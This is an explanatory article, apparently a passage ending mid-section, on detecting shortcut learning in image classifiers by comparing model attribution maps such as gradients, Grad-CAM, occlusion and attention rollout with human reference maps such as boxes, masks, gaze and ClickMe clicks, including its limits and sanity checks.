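# Comparing a vision model's attention with a human reference to detect shortcut learning

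## What the comparison is meant to show

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the task. One common check for it in image classification compares two maps of the same picture. One map shows which regions influenced the model's output, and the other shows which regions a person, often an expert, marked as relevant or looked at. Researchers score how closely the maps match and treat poor agreement as a sign that the model relies on a shortcut.

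In an early case, *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. The benchmark has 9,963 photographs, and classifiers have to name which of 20 kinds of object appear in each. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gave a fuller account of the comparison. One classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that condenses many local descriptors of an image into one long vector and applies a linear classifier to it. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two were almost equally good at recognizing horses. Average precision, which measures how reliably a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network.

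The researchers then split each model's output score into contributions from individual pixels. The largest contributions lay on the horse and rider for the deep network, but on a copyright tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector model. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs often carried a watermark. Nobody had noticed this in almost a decade of work with the benchmark. When the researchers erased the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse.

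The map raised the suspicion here, and the two edits confirmed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also took a step towards automating the suspicion. The benchmark comes with boxes that people drew around the objects, so the researchers computed, for each class, the ratio

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean positive contribution per pixel outside the boxes}}{\text{mean positive contribution per pixel inside the boxes}}$$

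where both means run only over pixels with a positive contribution. A large ratio suggests that the model draws on the background. For most classes the ratio was much higher for the Fisher vector model than for the network. This is already the comparison in a simple form: a map from the model, a region from people, and a number that relates them.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

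Researchers often call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates the name with shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines the term more carefully by sorting decision rules according to the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on images that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three kinds of image.

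In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when position no longer matches shape, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the training data (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and a test set with the same layout cannot show which one the network learned.

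A short inequality shows why. Let $P$ be the distribution that supplies both training and test images, $f$ the intended rule and $g$ the shortcut. The two rules can differ in accuracy only on images to which they give different answers, so

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_P(g)| \le P\big(f(x) \ne g(x)\big).$$

If the cue almost always accompanies the object, the right-hand side is close to zero. A larger test set from $P$ makes the estimates of both accuracies more precise but still cannot distinguish the rules. That requires a different distribution, in which $f$ and $g$ often disagree. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models, gives a reason why learners end up with $g$. It defines a shortcut as a rule that matches the target on every training input but has a shorter description than the target, so a learner biased towards simple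 rules will select it.

Real shortcuts are less clear-cut than this definition. The tag appeared on only a fifth of the horse pictures, and the Fisher vector model combined it with hurdles and other scenery from show jumping. A chest X-ray classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. It could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common the disease was at each hospital, but it did badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen.

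The direct way to detect a shortcut is to test the model on images that break the correlation it relies on, but someone has to guess that correlation first. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, presents avoiding this guess as the main advantage of comparing the model's attention with a human reference, because a developer needs to know only where the right evidence is, not what the wrong evidence might be.

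### Three things called attention

Descriptions of the method often speak of comparing a model's attention with human attention. The word covers three different quantities.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. In each layer, it computes for every patch a weighted average of all the patches' contents, using non-negative attention weights that sum to one. These weights are an intermediate step, so a patch can have a large weight and make no difference to the answer if later layers discard what it contributed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that researchers had treated attention mechanisms as interpretable by design until later work on language models cast doubt on this. They argue that claims of inherent interpretability need the same testing as other explanations.

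People also use "attention" for a map of what influenced the output. Such a map doesn't require an attention mechanism, so even the Fisher vector model, which has none, has one. The simplest version gives each pixel $x_i$ the value $|\partial y_{\text{cat}} / \partial x_i|$, which is how fast the cat score changes when that pixel changes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces this gradient as a form of attention implicit in many networks, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

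Eye trackers record where a person looks as a sequence of fixations, and *Relating Blindsight and AI* (2022) calls the resulting picture of viewing time a saliency map. Machine-learning textbooks use the same term for the gradient map, so two papers can both report "saliency maps" but measure different things.

More specific terms avoid the muddle. A *model map* is an array over the image that scores how much each pixel or patch mattered to the model's output. A *reference map* is the human side of the comparison: a mask, a box, a set of clicks or a heatmap of gaze that indicates where the relevant evidence lies. The pixels it marks as relevant form the *reference region*. An *agreement score* is a number for how well the two maps coincide on one image, or on average over a dataset. Bang and colleagues write the average as

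$$EA_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the score on image $i$ and $N$ the number of images.

*Reliance* is the dependence of a model's output on a feature, which a researcher shows by changing the feature and watching the output, as with the erased tag. A network can encode information without relying on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites work on clinical models that often encoded a patient's age or sex, though this did not always drive unfair predictions. *Faithfulness* is how well a model map matches what changes the output. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere.

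### Four premises between the score and the model

Bang and colleagues give the usual interpretation of the score, which is that a high value means the model consistently relies on the features that matter to people, and a low value means it uses something else. The score compares two maps, so inferring what the model relies on requires four premises.

1. The model map shows what the model uses.
2. The reference map marks valid evidence, and all of it.
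3. The agreement score captures how far the two maps overlap.
4. A feature in the right place is the right feature.

Both readings need a faithful model map. If the map is wrong, a low score may not reflect how the model works, and a high score may be an accident. But agreement with people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, classifies the expectation that a model should focus where a human would as plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that no test of faithfulness should use human-provided labels, because such labels express what a model ought to do, and an explanation also has to work when the model is wrong.

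The same agreement score is also used for two purposes, and it cannot serve both at once. Researchers who develop map methods use it to grade the map, assuming they can trust the model, while researchers who look for shortcuts use it to grade the model, assuming they can trust the map. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that if a model decides in a strange way, a faithful map of it will look implausible and get an undeservedly poor score. That poor score is what a researcher looking for shortcuts wants, but only if there is independent evidence that the map is faithful.

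The premise about the reference has two parts, which support different conclusions. Concluding from a low score that the model uses invalid evidence requires a complete reference, because otherwise the model may have found good evidence that nobody marked. Bang and colleagues marked the mouth as the reference for a smile classifier, found that their unbiased model also used cheeks and eyes, and conceded that a person can judge a smile by those as well. A high score shows that the evidence is valid only if the reference contains nothing invalid. A box around a horse, for example, also includes grass and perhaps part of a fence. People also cannot mark evidence or exclude cues that they cannot see. Achara and colleagues note that networks can predict a person's sex from a brain scan, while clinicians generally cannot identify the features that would let them do so reliably.

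The premise about the score matters because a score can be low for a model that uses good evidence and high for one that relies partly on a shortcut. Suppose a model recognises horses by the head alone. A score that divides the overlap of the two regions by their combined area will be low, even though the head is good evidence. A score that checks only whether the strongest pixel lies on the horse will be perfect, and would still be perfect if the second strongest pixel lay on a copyright tag.

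Evidence from outside a complete reference region is wrong whatever it consists of, but evidence from inside may still be a shortcut, such as the colour of the object. Only the favourable conclusion therefore depends on the premise that the right place means the right feature. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a husky with two maps of a network's evidence, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Both fall on the dog, and neither shows what the network does with those pixels. Geirhos and colleagues criticise the tacit assumption that a machine which performs like a person must work like a person. Comparing maps tests this assumption only for location. We still have to assume that a model which used the same part of the picture as the expert also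 used it in the same way.

### A low score as a warning, a high score as a clearance

A low score is a warning that something may be wrong, and it prompts a follow-up test. If the model relied on valid evidence after all, the warning was a *false alarm*, and the only loss is the time spent on the test. A high score is treated as a clearance, meaning that the model is free of shortcuts, and it usually ends the search. If the model does rely on a shortcut, the high score gives *false reassurance*, and the model is put into use with the shortcut undetected.

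Reviews of medical AI tend to favour using these maps to warn of a flawed model. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* considers them best suited to detecting that a model has the wrong focus, and less suited to explaining it. Its example is a group of covid-19 models for chest X-rays that used parts of the image outside the lungs, such as the marker for a portable machine, which is generally used for sicker patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns against treating the maps as reassurance, since a map that fits clinical intuition can hide a model's fragility and add to misplaced trust.

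Averaging scores across pictures makes a good result even weaker evidence that the model has not learned a shortcut. In a hypothetical example, a horse classifier scores 0.7 on the 80% of pictures without a tag and 0.1 on the 20% with one. Its average is 0.58, which looks unremarkable next to 0.7, so the average mostly hides the low scores that would warn of a shortcut.

The deep network in the horse study is an example of this going wrong with real data. It had compared well with the Fisher vector model, its maps for aeroplanes generally centred on the aircraft, and the classes with unusually high background ratios were indoor ones such as chairs and sofas. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted its maps into clusters by computer, they found that for some aeroplane pictures it used the padding, a border of repeated edge pixels that makes each image square. They had missed this when they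 inspected the maps for all 20 classes by eye. Around aeroplanes, the padding is mostly plain blue sky. Changing how they padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

How much weight either reading deserves is partly an empirical matter. A low score favours the hypothesis of a shortcut by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{low} \mid \text{shortcut})}{P(\text{low} \mid \text{valid evidence})},$$

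and a high score favours valid evidence by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{high} \mid \text{valid evidence})}{P(\text{high} \mid \text{shortcut})}.$$

Researchers can estimate these rates by planting a shortcut themselves, but only for the kind of shortcut they plant. A model that uses a cue in the corner of the picture should rarely score high, but one that uses a cue on the object itself may score high about as often as a sound model. In that case the second factor is close to one, and a high score gives almost no information about whether the model uses the shortcut.

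## How the model's map is computed and whether it reports what the model uses

An agreement score is informative about a model only if the model map shows what the model uses. Methods for computing such maps measure different quantities, so they can highlight different places for the same network and picture. The maps in the horse study came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it so that the total stays the same. Studies that compare networks with human gaze often use other methods. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) names Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and attention rollout for vision transformers.

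### Gradients

Let $F_c(x)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$. The gradient map, $M_i = |\partial F_c(x) / \partial x_i|$, measures how sensitive the score is to a slight change in each pixel. Removing the pixel's content can have a very different effect. Suppose the score is $F_c(x) = \min(v, 1)$, where $v$ is the visibility of a copyright tag in the image, so the score stops rising once the tag is clear enough. At $v = 2$ the gradient is zero and the tag is missing from the map, even though erasing it would lower the score from 1 to 0.

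Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by $x - x' = 2$ gives 1, the whole drop. In general, the values over all pixels sum to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. However, the result depends on the baseline. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a value of zero however the network uses it, so a black marker on an X-ray cannot show up on a map computed from a black baseline.

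The two methods give different maps even for a linear model, $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. The gradient map ranks pixels by the size of $w_i$, while integrated gradients from a black baseline give $w_i x_i$. A dark pixel with a large weight can therefore rank first on the gradient map and last on the integrated gradients map. Both maps are correct, but the first measures the score's sensitivity to a pixel and the second measures the pixel's contribution to this particular score.

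### Grad-CAM

The last convolutional layer of a network outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each cell in a feature map records how strongly some learned pattern is present in that part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

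It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative cells to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Take two feature maps with weights 0.5 and 1:

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} + 1\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both corners matter equally. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is $\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{bmatrix}$, and the ReLU turns it into $\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$. The network still uses the bottom right corner, now as evidence against the class, but the map no longer shows it. Similarly, if a classifier lowers its pneumonia score whenever it detects one hospital's marker, the marker will not appear on the pneumonia map. It may still appear on the map for another class if the network also treats it as evidence for that class.

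Averaging the gradients can also put evidence in the wrong place. A weight of 0.5 could come from a gradient of 0.5 in all four cells, or from a gradient of 2 in the top left cell and zero in the others. In the second case, a feature map $\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix}$ contributes 2 to both the top left and bottom right cells, although a small change in the bottom right cell would not affect the score. This can't happen in networks that average each feature map over the grid before a final linear layer, because the gradient is then the same in every cell. Many convolutional classifiers are built this way, but transformers that classify from a separate token are not.

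### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion measures the effect of a region by hiding it. The researcher slides a grey or black patch over the image and records, for each position $P$, the drop

$$M_P = F_c(x) - F_c(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered}).$$

Erasing the copyright tag in the horse study was a single occlusion step. Occlusion is close to a direct test of reliance, but it can miss redundant evidence. If a network outputs $\max(\text{horse}, \text{tag})$ and both are clearly visible, covering either one leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears on the map.

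RISE hides many regions at once. It applies $N$ random masks $m_n$, which keep some pixels and black out the rest, and computes for every pixel

$$M_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F_c(x \odot m_n)\, m_{n,i},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. This is roughly the average score over the masks that leave pixel $i$ visible. If each mask hides the horse and the tag independently half the time, both get the value 1. An irrelevant pixel still gets 0.75, though, because the horse or the tag is usually visible alongside it, and this helps explain why RISE maps tend to look diffuse.

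Covering regions is slow because the network has to process every covered image. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 map methods on eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and measured about 11 seconds per image for occlusion, 0.67 seconds for RISE and 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

### Attention weights and influence

A vision transformer seems to make all this unnecessary, since it already computes a weight for every patch. But the weight is only one factor in what a patch contributes. Many vision transformers classify from an extra *class token* that collects information from the patches. In a single attention step it receives

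$$z = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on patch $i$ and $v_i$ is the content that the patch passes on. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and content close to zero contributes almost nothing.

After the first layer, the vector at each patch's position also contains information from other patches, so a large weight on that position in the last layer does not mean that the evidence came from that patch. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives this as a reason to treat attention maps only as qualitative pictures. *DEX-AR* (2026), which proposes a map method for models that generate text about images, includes raw attention only as a control. To compute this control, it averages the weights from the latest token to the image patches over the attention heads (the parallel sets of weights in each layer), then sums them over layers and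 generated words.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jain and colleagues replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones, focused on other input tokens, and found that the prediction hardly changed. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) objects to such experiments because a model learns its attention weights jointly with its other parameters, so changing the weights alone is not meaningful. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't support reading the weights alone as a measure of importance.

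Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing. It averages the weights over heads into a matrix $A_l$ for each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ because every token also carries its own content forward, and multiplies the results:

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

The map is the class token's row of the last $R_l$. Suppose patch $p$ attends only to patch $q$ in the first layer, and the class token attends only to $p$ in the second. Raw attention in the last layer gives $p$ a score of 1 and $q$ a score of 0. Rollout gives the class token ½ and each patch ¼. The patches score equally because half of what $p$ passed on came from $q$.

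Rollout still leaves out the content vectors, and $F_c$ does not appear anywhere in its formula. It therefore produces the same map for every class and cannot separate evidence for a horse from evidence for a sports car. Gradient-weighted attention brings the class back in. A common version multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, keeps the positive products and averages them over the $H$ heads:

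$$\bar{A}_l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A_{l,h}} \odot A_{l,h}\right), \qquad R_l = (I + \bar{A}_l)\,R_{l-1}.$$

A weight now counts only if increasing it would raise the class score. As in Grad-CAM, the ReLU removes evidence against the class.

The difference between routing and influence matters for agreement scores. Knights adjusted only the self-attention weights of a vision transformer, using human gaze as the target. The rollout maps moved closer to human gaze on all five measures, while accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, corrupted and unusual photographs. He concludes that training can make a transformer's attention more human-like without reducing its accuracy. But neither the unchanged accuracy nor the rollout maps can show whether the network came to rely on different parts of the image or only passed information around differently.

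### Coarse grids, patches and the choice of method

Most of these maps have far fewer independent values than the image has pixels. A convolutional network typically reduces a 224×224-pixel image to a 7×7 grid by its last layer, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels. The common transformer ViT-B/16 divides the same image into a 14×14 grid of 16×16-pixel patches. Researchers usually interpolate the grid to the image's size before scoring it, as *DAVE* (2026) does for methods that work at patch resolution. Interpolation makes the map look smooth but adds no information about where in a cell the evidence lies. If a small tag beside a horse's hoof shares a cell with the hoof, the map cannot show whether the network uses the tag or the hoof.

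Coarse cells also limit how high a score can go. If a reference region of 32×32 pixels, the size of one cell, straddles four cells equally, a map that highlights exactly those four cells covers four times the region's area, and the overlap divided by the combined area is 0.25. Interpolation changes the score, but it only estimates what lies inside the cells. A more precise map would still give only a location, which may not be enough. In user tests, Fel (2024, *Sparks of Explainability*) found such maps good enough for identifying biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones.

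The method used to compute the map can change the verdict on a model. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Nishankar and colleagues measured how often the map's strongest pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random point would fall inside the box about 60% of the time. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, Swin-B is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and EfficientViT-B2 is a transformer with a linear form of attention that needs less computation.

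| Map method | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Each column uses the same network and photographs, so the differences within it come entirely from the method. Someone who checked EfficientViT-B2 with Grad-CAM would suspect it of using the background, while someone who used integrated gradients would not. For Swin-B, the reverse is true. Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to its linear attention, which spreads information from the whole image into every cell of the last grid.

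A method's performance on one network does not reliably predict its performance on another. The rankings of the methods on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some methods also cannot be applied to some networks. Rollout needs a class token with attention to all patches, which only one of the seven transformers had, so it cannot be used to compare architectures.

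### Checks that randomise the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some popular maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without training. They proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot depend on what the network learned.

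When the network's weights were randomized, the gradient map and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, hardly changed either. Such maps are especially misleading when compared with a human reference, because a map that outlines a horse falls on the horse whatever the network has learned. Even a random network could therefore get a good agreement score.

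Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the bird in the test picture was still visible on the map because the formula multiplies by the image. The absolute values also stayed correlated with the original map, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost at once. Only the signs reliably changed with the network, yet many comparisons discard them. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, took absolute values and rescaled every map from 0 to 1 before scoring it.

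Later work found that these tests are weaker evidence about a method than they first seemed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise passes the weight randomisation test almost perfectly, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity under the usual measure. The test therefore favours noisy methods. They also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If those layers form a function $g$ and the untouched lower layers a function $\phi$, the network computes $g(\phi(x))$. Any part of the image that $\phi$ ignores is irrelevant both before and after randomisation, and an accurate map must show it as irrelevant both times. In their occlusion tests, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were clearly more faithful than the plain gradient,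 even though they had done worse in the randomisation test.

The test result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed. A method that fails on one task may therefore still be suitable for others, and even a method that passes may produce unfaithful maps. Comparing trained and untrained networks is still useful for checking a particular agreement score. If an untrained copy of the network scores nearly as well as the trained one, the agreement comes from the images and the map method rather than from anything the network learned.

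### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion test the map against the network's output. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance according to the map, and records the class probability after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $K$ steps, the deletion score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} F_c\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

the area under the curve. A faithful map should make the probability fall early. If it goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.35; if it goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 0.6, which is worse. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better. Neither measure uses a human reference, so both can test a map without assuming that the network looks where people do.

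But removed pixels have to be replaced, and the result depends on the replacement. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Filling a pixel with black changes the output by the pixel's weight times its brightness, $w_i x_i$, which favours integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. Adding random noise changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, which favours the gradient map. For example, if a dark pixel has weight 3 and brightness 0.1, and a bright pixel has weight 1 and brightness 0.9, black fill changes the output by 0.3 for the dark pixel and 0.9 for the bright one. Noise averaging 0.5 changes it by 1.5 and 0.5, so the two methods rank the pixels in opposite orders for the same model.

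The ranking of map methods also changed with the fill when Picard and colleagues ran deletion on a real network, ResNet-50, with more than 15 methods and over 2,000 images. Insertion rankings were much more stable, but that stability came from a flaw in the score. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated on images far from anything the network had seen in training, so maps scored well mostly by quickly restoring a recognisable picture. The network also confidently predicted a class for images made entirely of fill. None of the usual fills removed the information while keeping the image close to what the network had seen in training. Picard and colleagues found the same instability in deletion rankings with a vision transformer.

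Insertion and deletion can also disagree about which of two models has the better maps, as they did in a brain-tumour study by Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

Subject to these reservations, recent tests on transformers mostly rank rollout below methods that take the output into account. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) replaced all 196 patches with zeros one by one, once starting from the least important patch and once from the most important. It measured faithfulness as the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34, the gradient-based AGCAM 0.37 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. The gap was wider on a task with only two classes of object, where rollout scored 0.15 and the others 0.40 to 0.46. Rollout's deficit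 is large, but BiCAM's lead over AGCAM on ImageNet is so small that filling the patches with something other than zeros might reverse it.

The gap is smaller for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that, on questions the model answered correctly, insertion scores were 0.54 for rollout, 0.56 for AttnLRP (a version of LRP for transformers) and 0.60 for the paper's own method, VTRACE. The scores were similar when the model answered wrongly, at 0.53, 0.57 and 0.59 respectively. This is encouraging for detecting shortcuts, which often show up in wrong answers.

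Some methods are now trained on these measures, which makes the measures less useful as independent tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains for deletion and insertion by learning to order the parts of an image, and it includes other measures to show that its gains are not just a product of that training. Using a different measure may not separate the methods, however. Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, which changes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the importance of those pixels in the map. With the standard set size of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, every method's average on every network was between −0.07 and 0.09. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that all the methods were equally good, though they limit this conclusion to the settings they used.

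### Human gaze as a map of an object detector

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, tested human gaze as if it were a model map. They trained two object detectors, Yolo-v5s and Faster-RCNN, on 69,400 driving photographs. People searched driving scenes for cars, trucks and buses, pressed a key when they thought they had found them all, and clicked where they had seen them. Forty-nine people viewed one set of 160 scenes and 27 viewed another. For each scene, the researchers combined everyone's fixations and blurred them by about one degree of visual angle.

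They ran the deletion and insertion tests on these gaze maps and on maps from Grad-CAM and several variants, including FullGrad-CAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of an average. The deletion test filled deleted areas with random colours, and the insertion test started from a black image. Although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked, their gaze maps were more faithful to both detectors than the standard maps in most cases on the insertion test. The gaze maps were also more faithful on the deletion test for Yolo-v5s, but not for Faster-RCNN, whose fragmented maps may make deletion scores unreliable.

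Image classifiers gave the opposite result. Liu and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from two classifiers with the gaze of people viewing the same 144 ImageNet photographs, who either named the object or explained why it belonged to its class. Gaze from both tasks was less faithful than Grad-CAM, though gaze from the explaining task came closer. They conclude that detectors and people use similar evidence, which the standard maps capture badly, while classifiers and people use partly different features.

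They then built a map method, HAG-XAI, with eight adjustable parameters that control how it weights and smooths the network's gradients and feature maps. They fitted these parameters to make the maps resemble human gaze. The fitting generally also made the detectors' maps more faithful, except on the deletion test for Faster-RCNN. In most cases, it made the classifiers' maps slightly less faithful.

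Most of the improvement for Yolo-v5s came from smoothing, which alone raised its insertion score from 0.010 to 0.081. Adding everything else raised the score to 0.084. This suggests that human gaze maps may have done well because blurring makes them smooth. Inserting a connected piece of a car may help a detector more than inserting scattered fragments, whether or not people and detectors look for the same evidence.

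The standard maps were a poor basis for judging these detectors. On scenes with a partly hidden vehicle, Faster-RCNN's Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of only 0.05 with human gaze, while its HAG-XAI maps reached 0.73. Treating the low Grad-CAM score as a sign of a shortcut would probably have raised a false alarm. The higher HAG-XAI score doesn't prove that the detector used sound evidence either, because the researchers had fitted that method to agree with people.

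Agreement with human gaze also poorly predicted which individual maps were faithful. Across images, a FullGrad-CAM map's similarity to gaze had a correlation of 0.09 with its insertion score for Faster-RCNN and 0.18 for Yolo-v5s. Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation with the deletion score for either detector.

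## What a human reference map records

Different kinds of human reference map record different things. People may draw a box around a horse to show where it is, or click on the parts they think make it recognisable. A camera can also record a radiologist's eye movements while they read an X-ray. The radiologist doesn't mark anything, so researchers infer from the gaze which parts were relevant. A model map can therefore agree with one reference and disagree with another for the same picture.

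### Boxes, masks and lesion outlines

A bounding box is a rectangle around an object, while a segmentation mask labels each pixel as part of the object or not. Both record where the object is but not which parts help identify it, so a patch of a horse's flank counts as much as its head. A mask excludes the background inside a box, but it takes more work to draw and also leaves out surroundings that may be legitimate evidence.

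In medicine the annotator has to be an expert, so these maps are scarce. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* compares model maps with boxes that a radiologist drew for part of ChestX-ray14, a public collection. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 880 of the collection's 112,200 images, less than 1%, have boxes. *MedicalPatchNet* trains on 223,414 chest X-rays labeled only as whole images, and takes its comparison masks from a separate collection.

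Some masks mark anatomy instead of disease. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* uses lung field outlines that the researchers drew by hand. Comparing a model's attention with such a mask can show that the model used a marker in the corner of the image, but not that it used the wrong feature inside the lungs. Anatomical regions also overlap because an X-ray projects a three-dimensional chest onto a flat image, so the same pixel can belong to both the heart and the lung behind it.

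REFLACX, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' dataset, has outlines of the abnormalities themselves. After dictating a report on an X-ray, a radiologist chose the abnormalities from a fixed list, drew one or more ellipses around each, and rated how certain they were, from "unlikely" (below 10%) to "consistent with" (above 90%). The ellipses mark where the radiologist saw each abnormality they had named. They are quick to draw but only roughly follow the shape of a lesion. The researchers collected them mainly to check their eye-tracking data, and considered them too laborious to collect on a large scale.

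### Clicks on informative parts

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) used an online game they built, ClickMe, to ask people directly which parts of an object were most informative for recognising its category. A player saw an ImageNet photograph with the category written above it and painted those parts with the mouse. Meanwhile, a neural network tried to recognise the object from the painted parts alone. The round ended when the network succeeded or after seven seconds, and the player scored more points the sooner it succeeded.

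Between February and September 2017, 1,235 ClickMe players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 pictures. The only payment was gift cards for the top scorers. An earlier version of the game, described in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), paired two human players and averaged their clicks at each pixel. Linsley and colleagues could not extend it beyond a few hundred images because matching up players was too hard. Even ClickMe produced only about 2.4 maps per picture, so the reference for any one picture comes from very few people.

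Linsley and colleagues argue that playing with a network did not teach people to click on what was useful to the network. The researchers had not told the players how the network processed the painted parts, and the 200 most active players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first.

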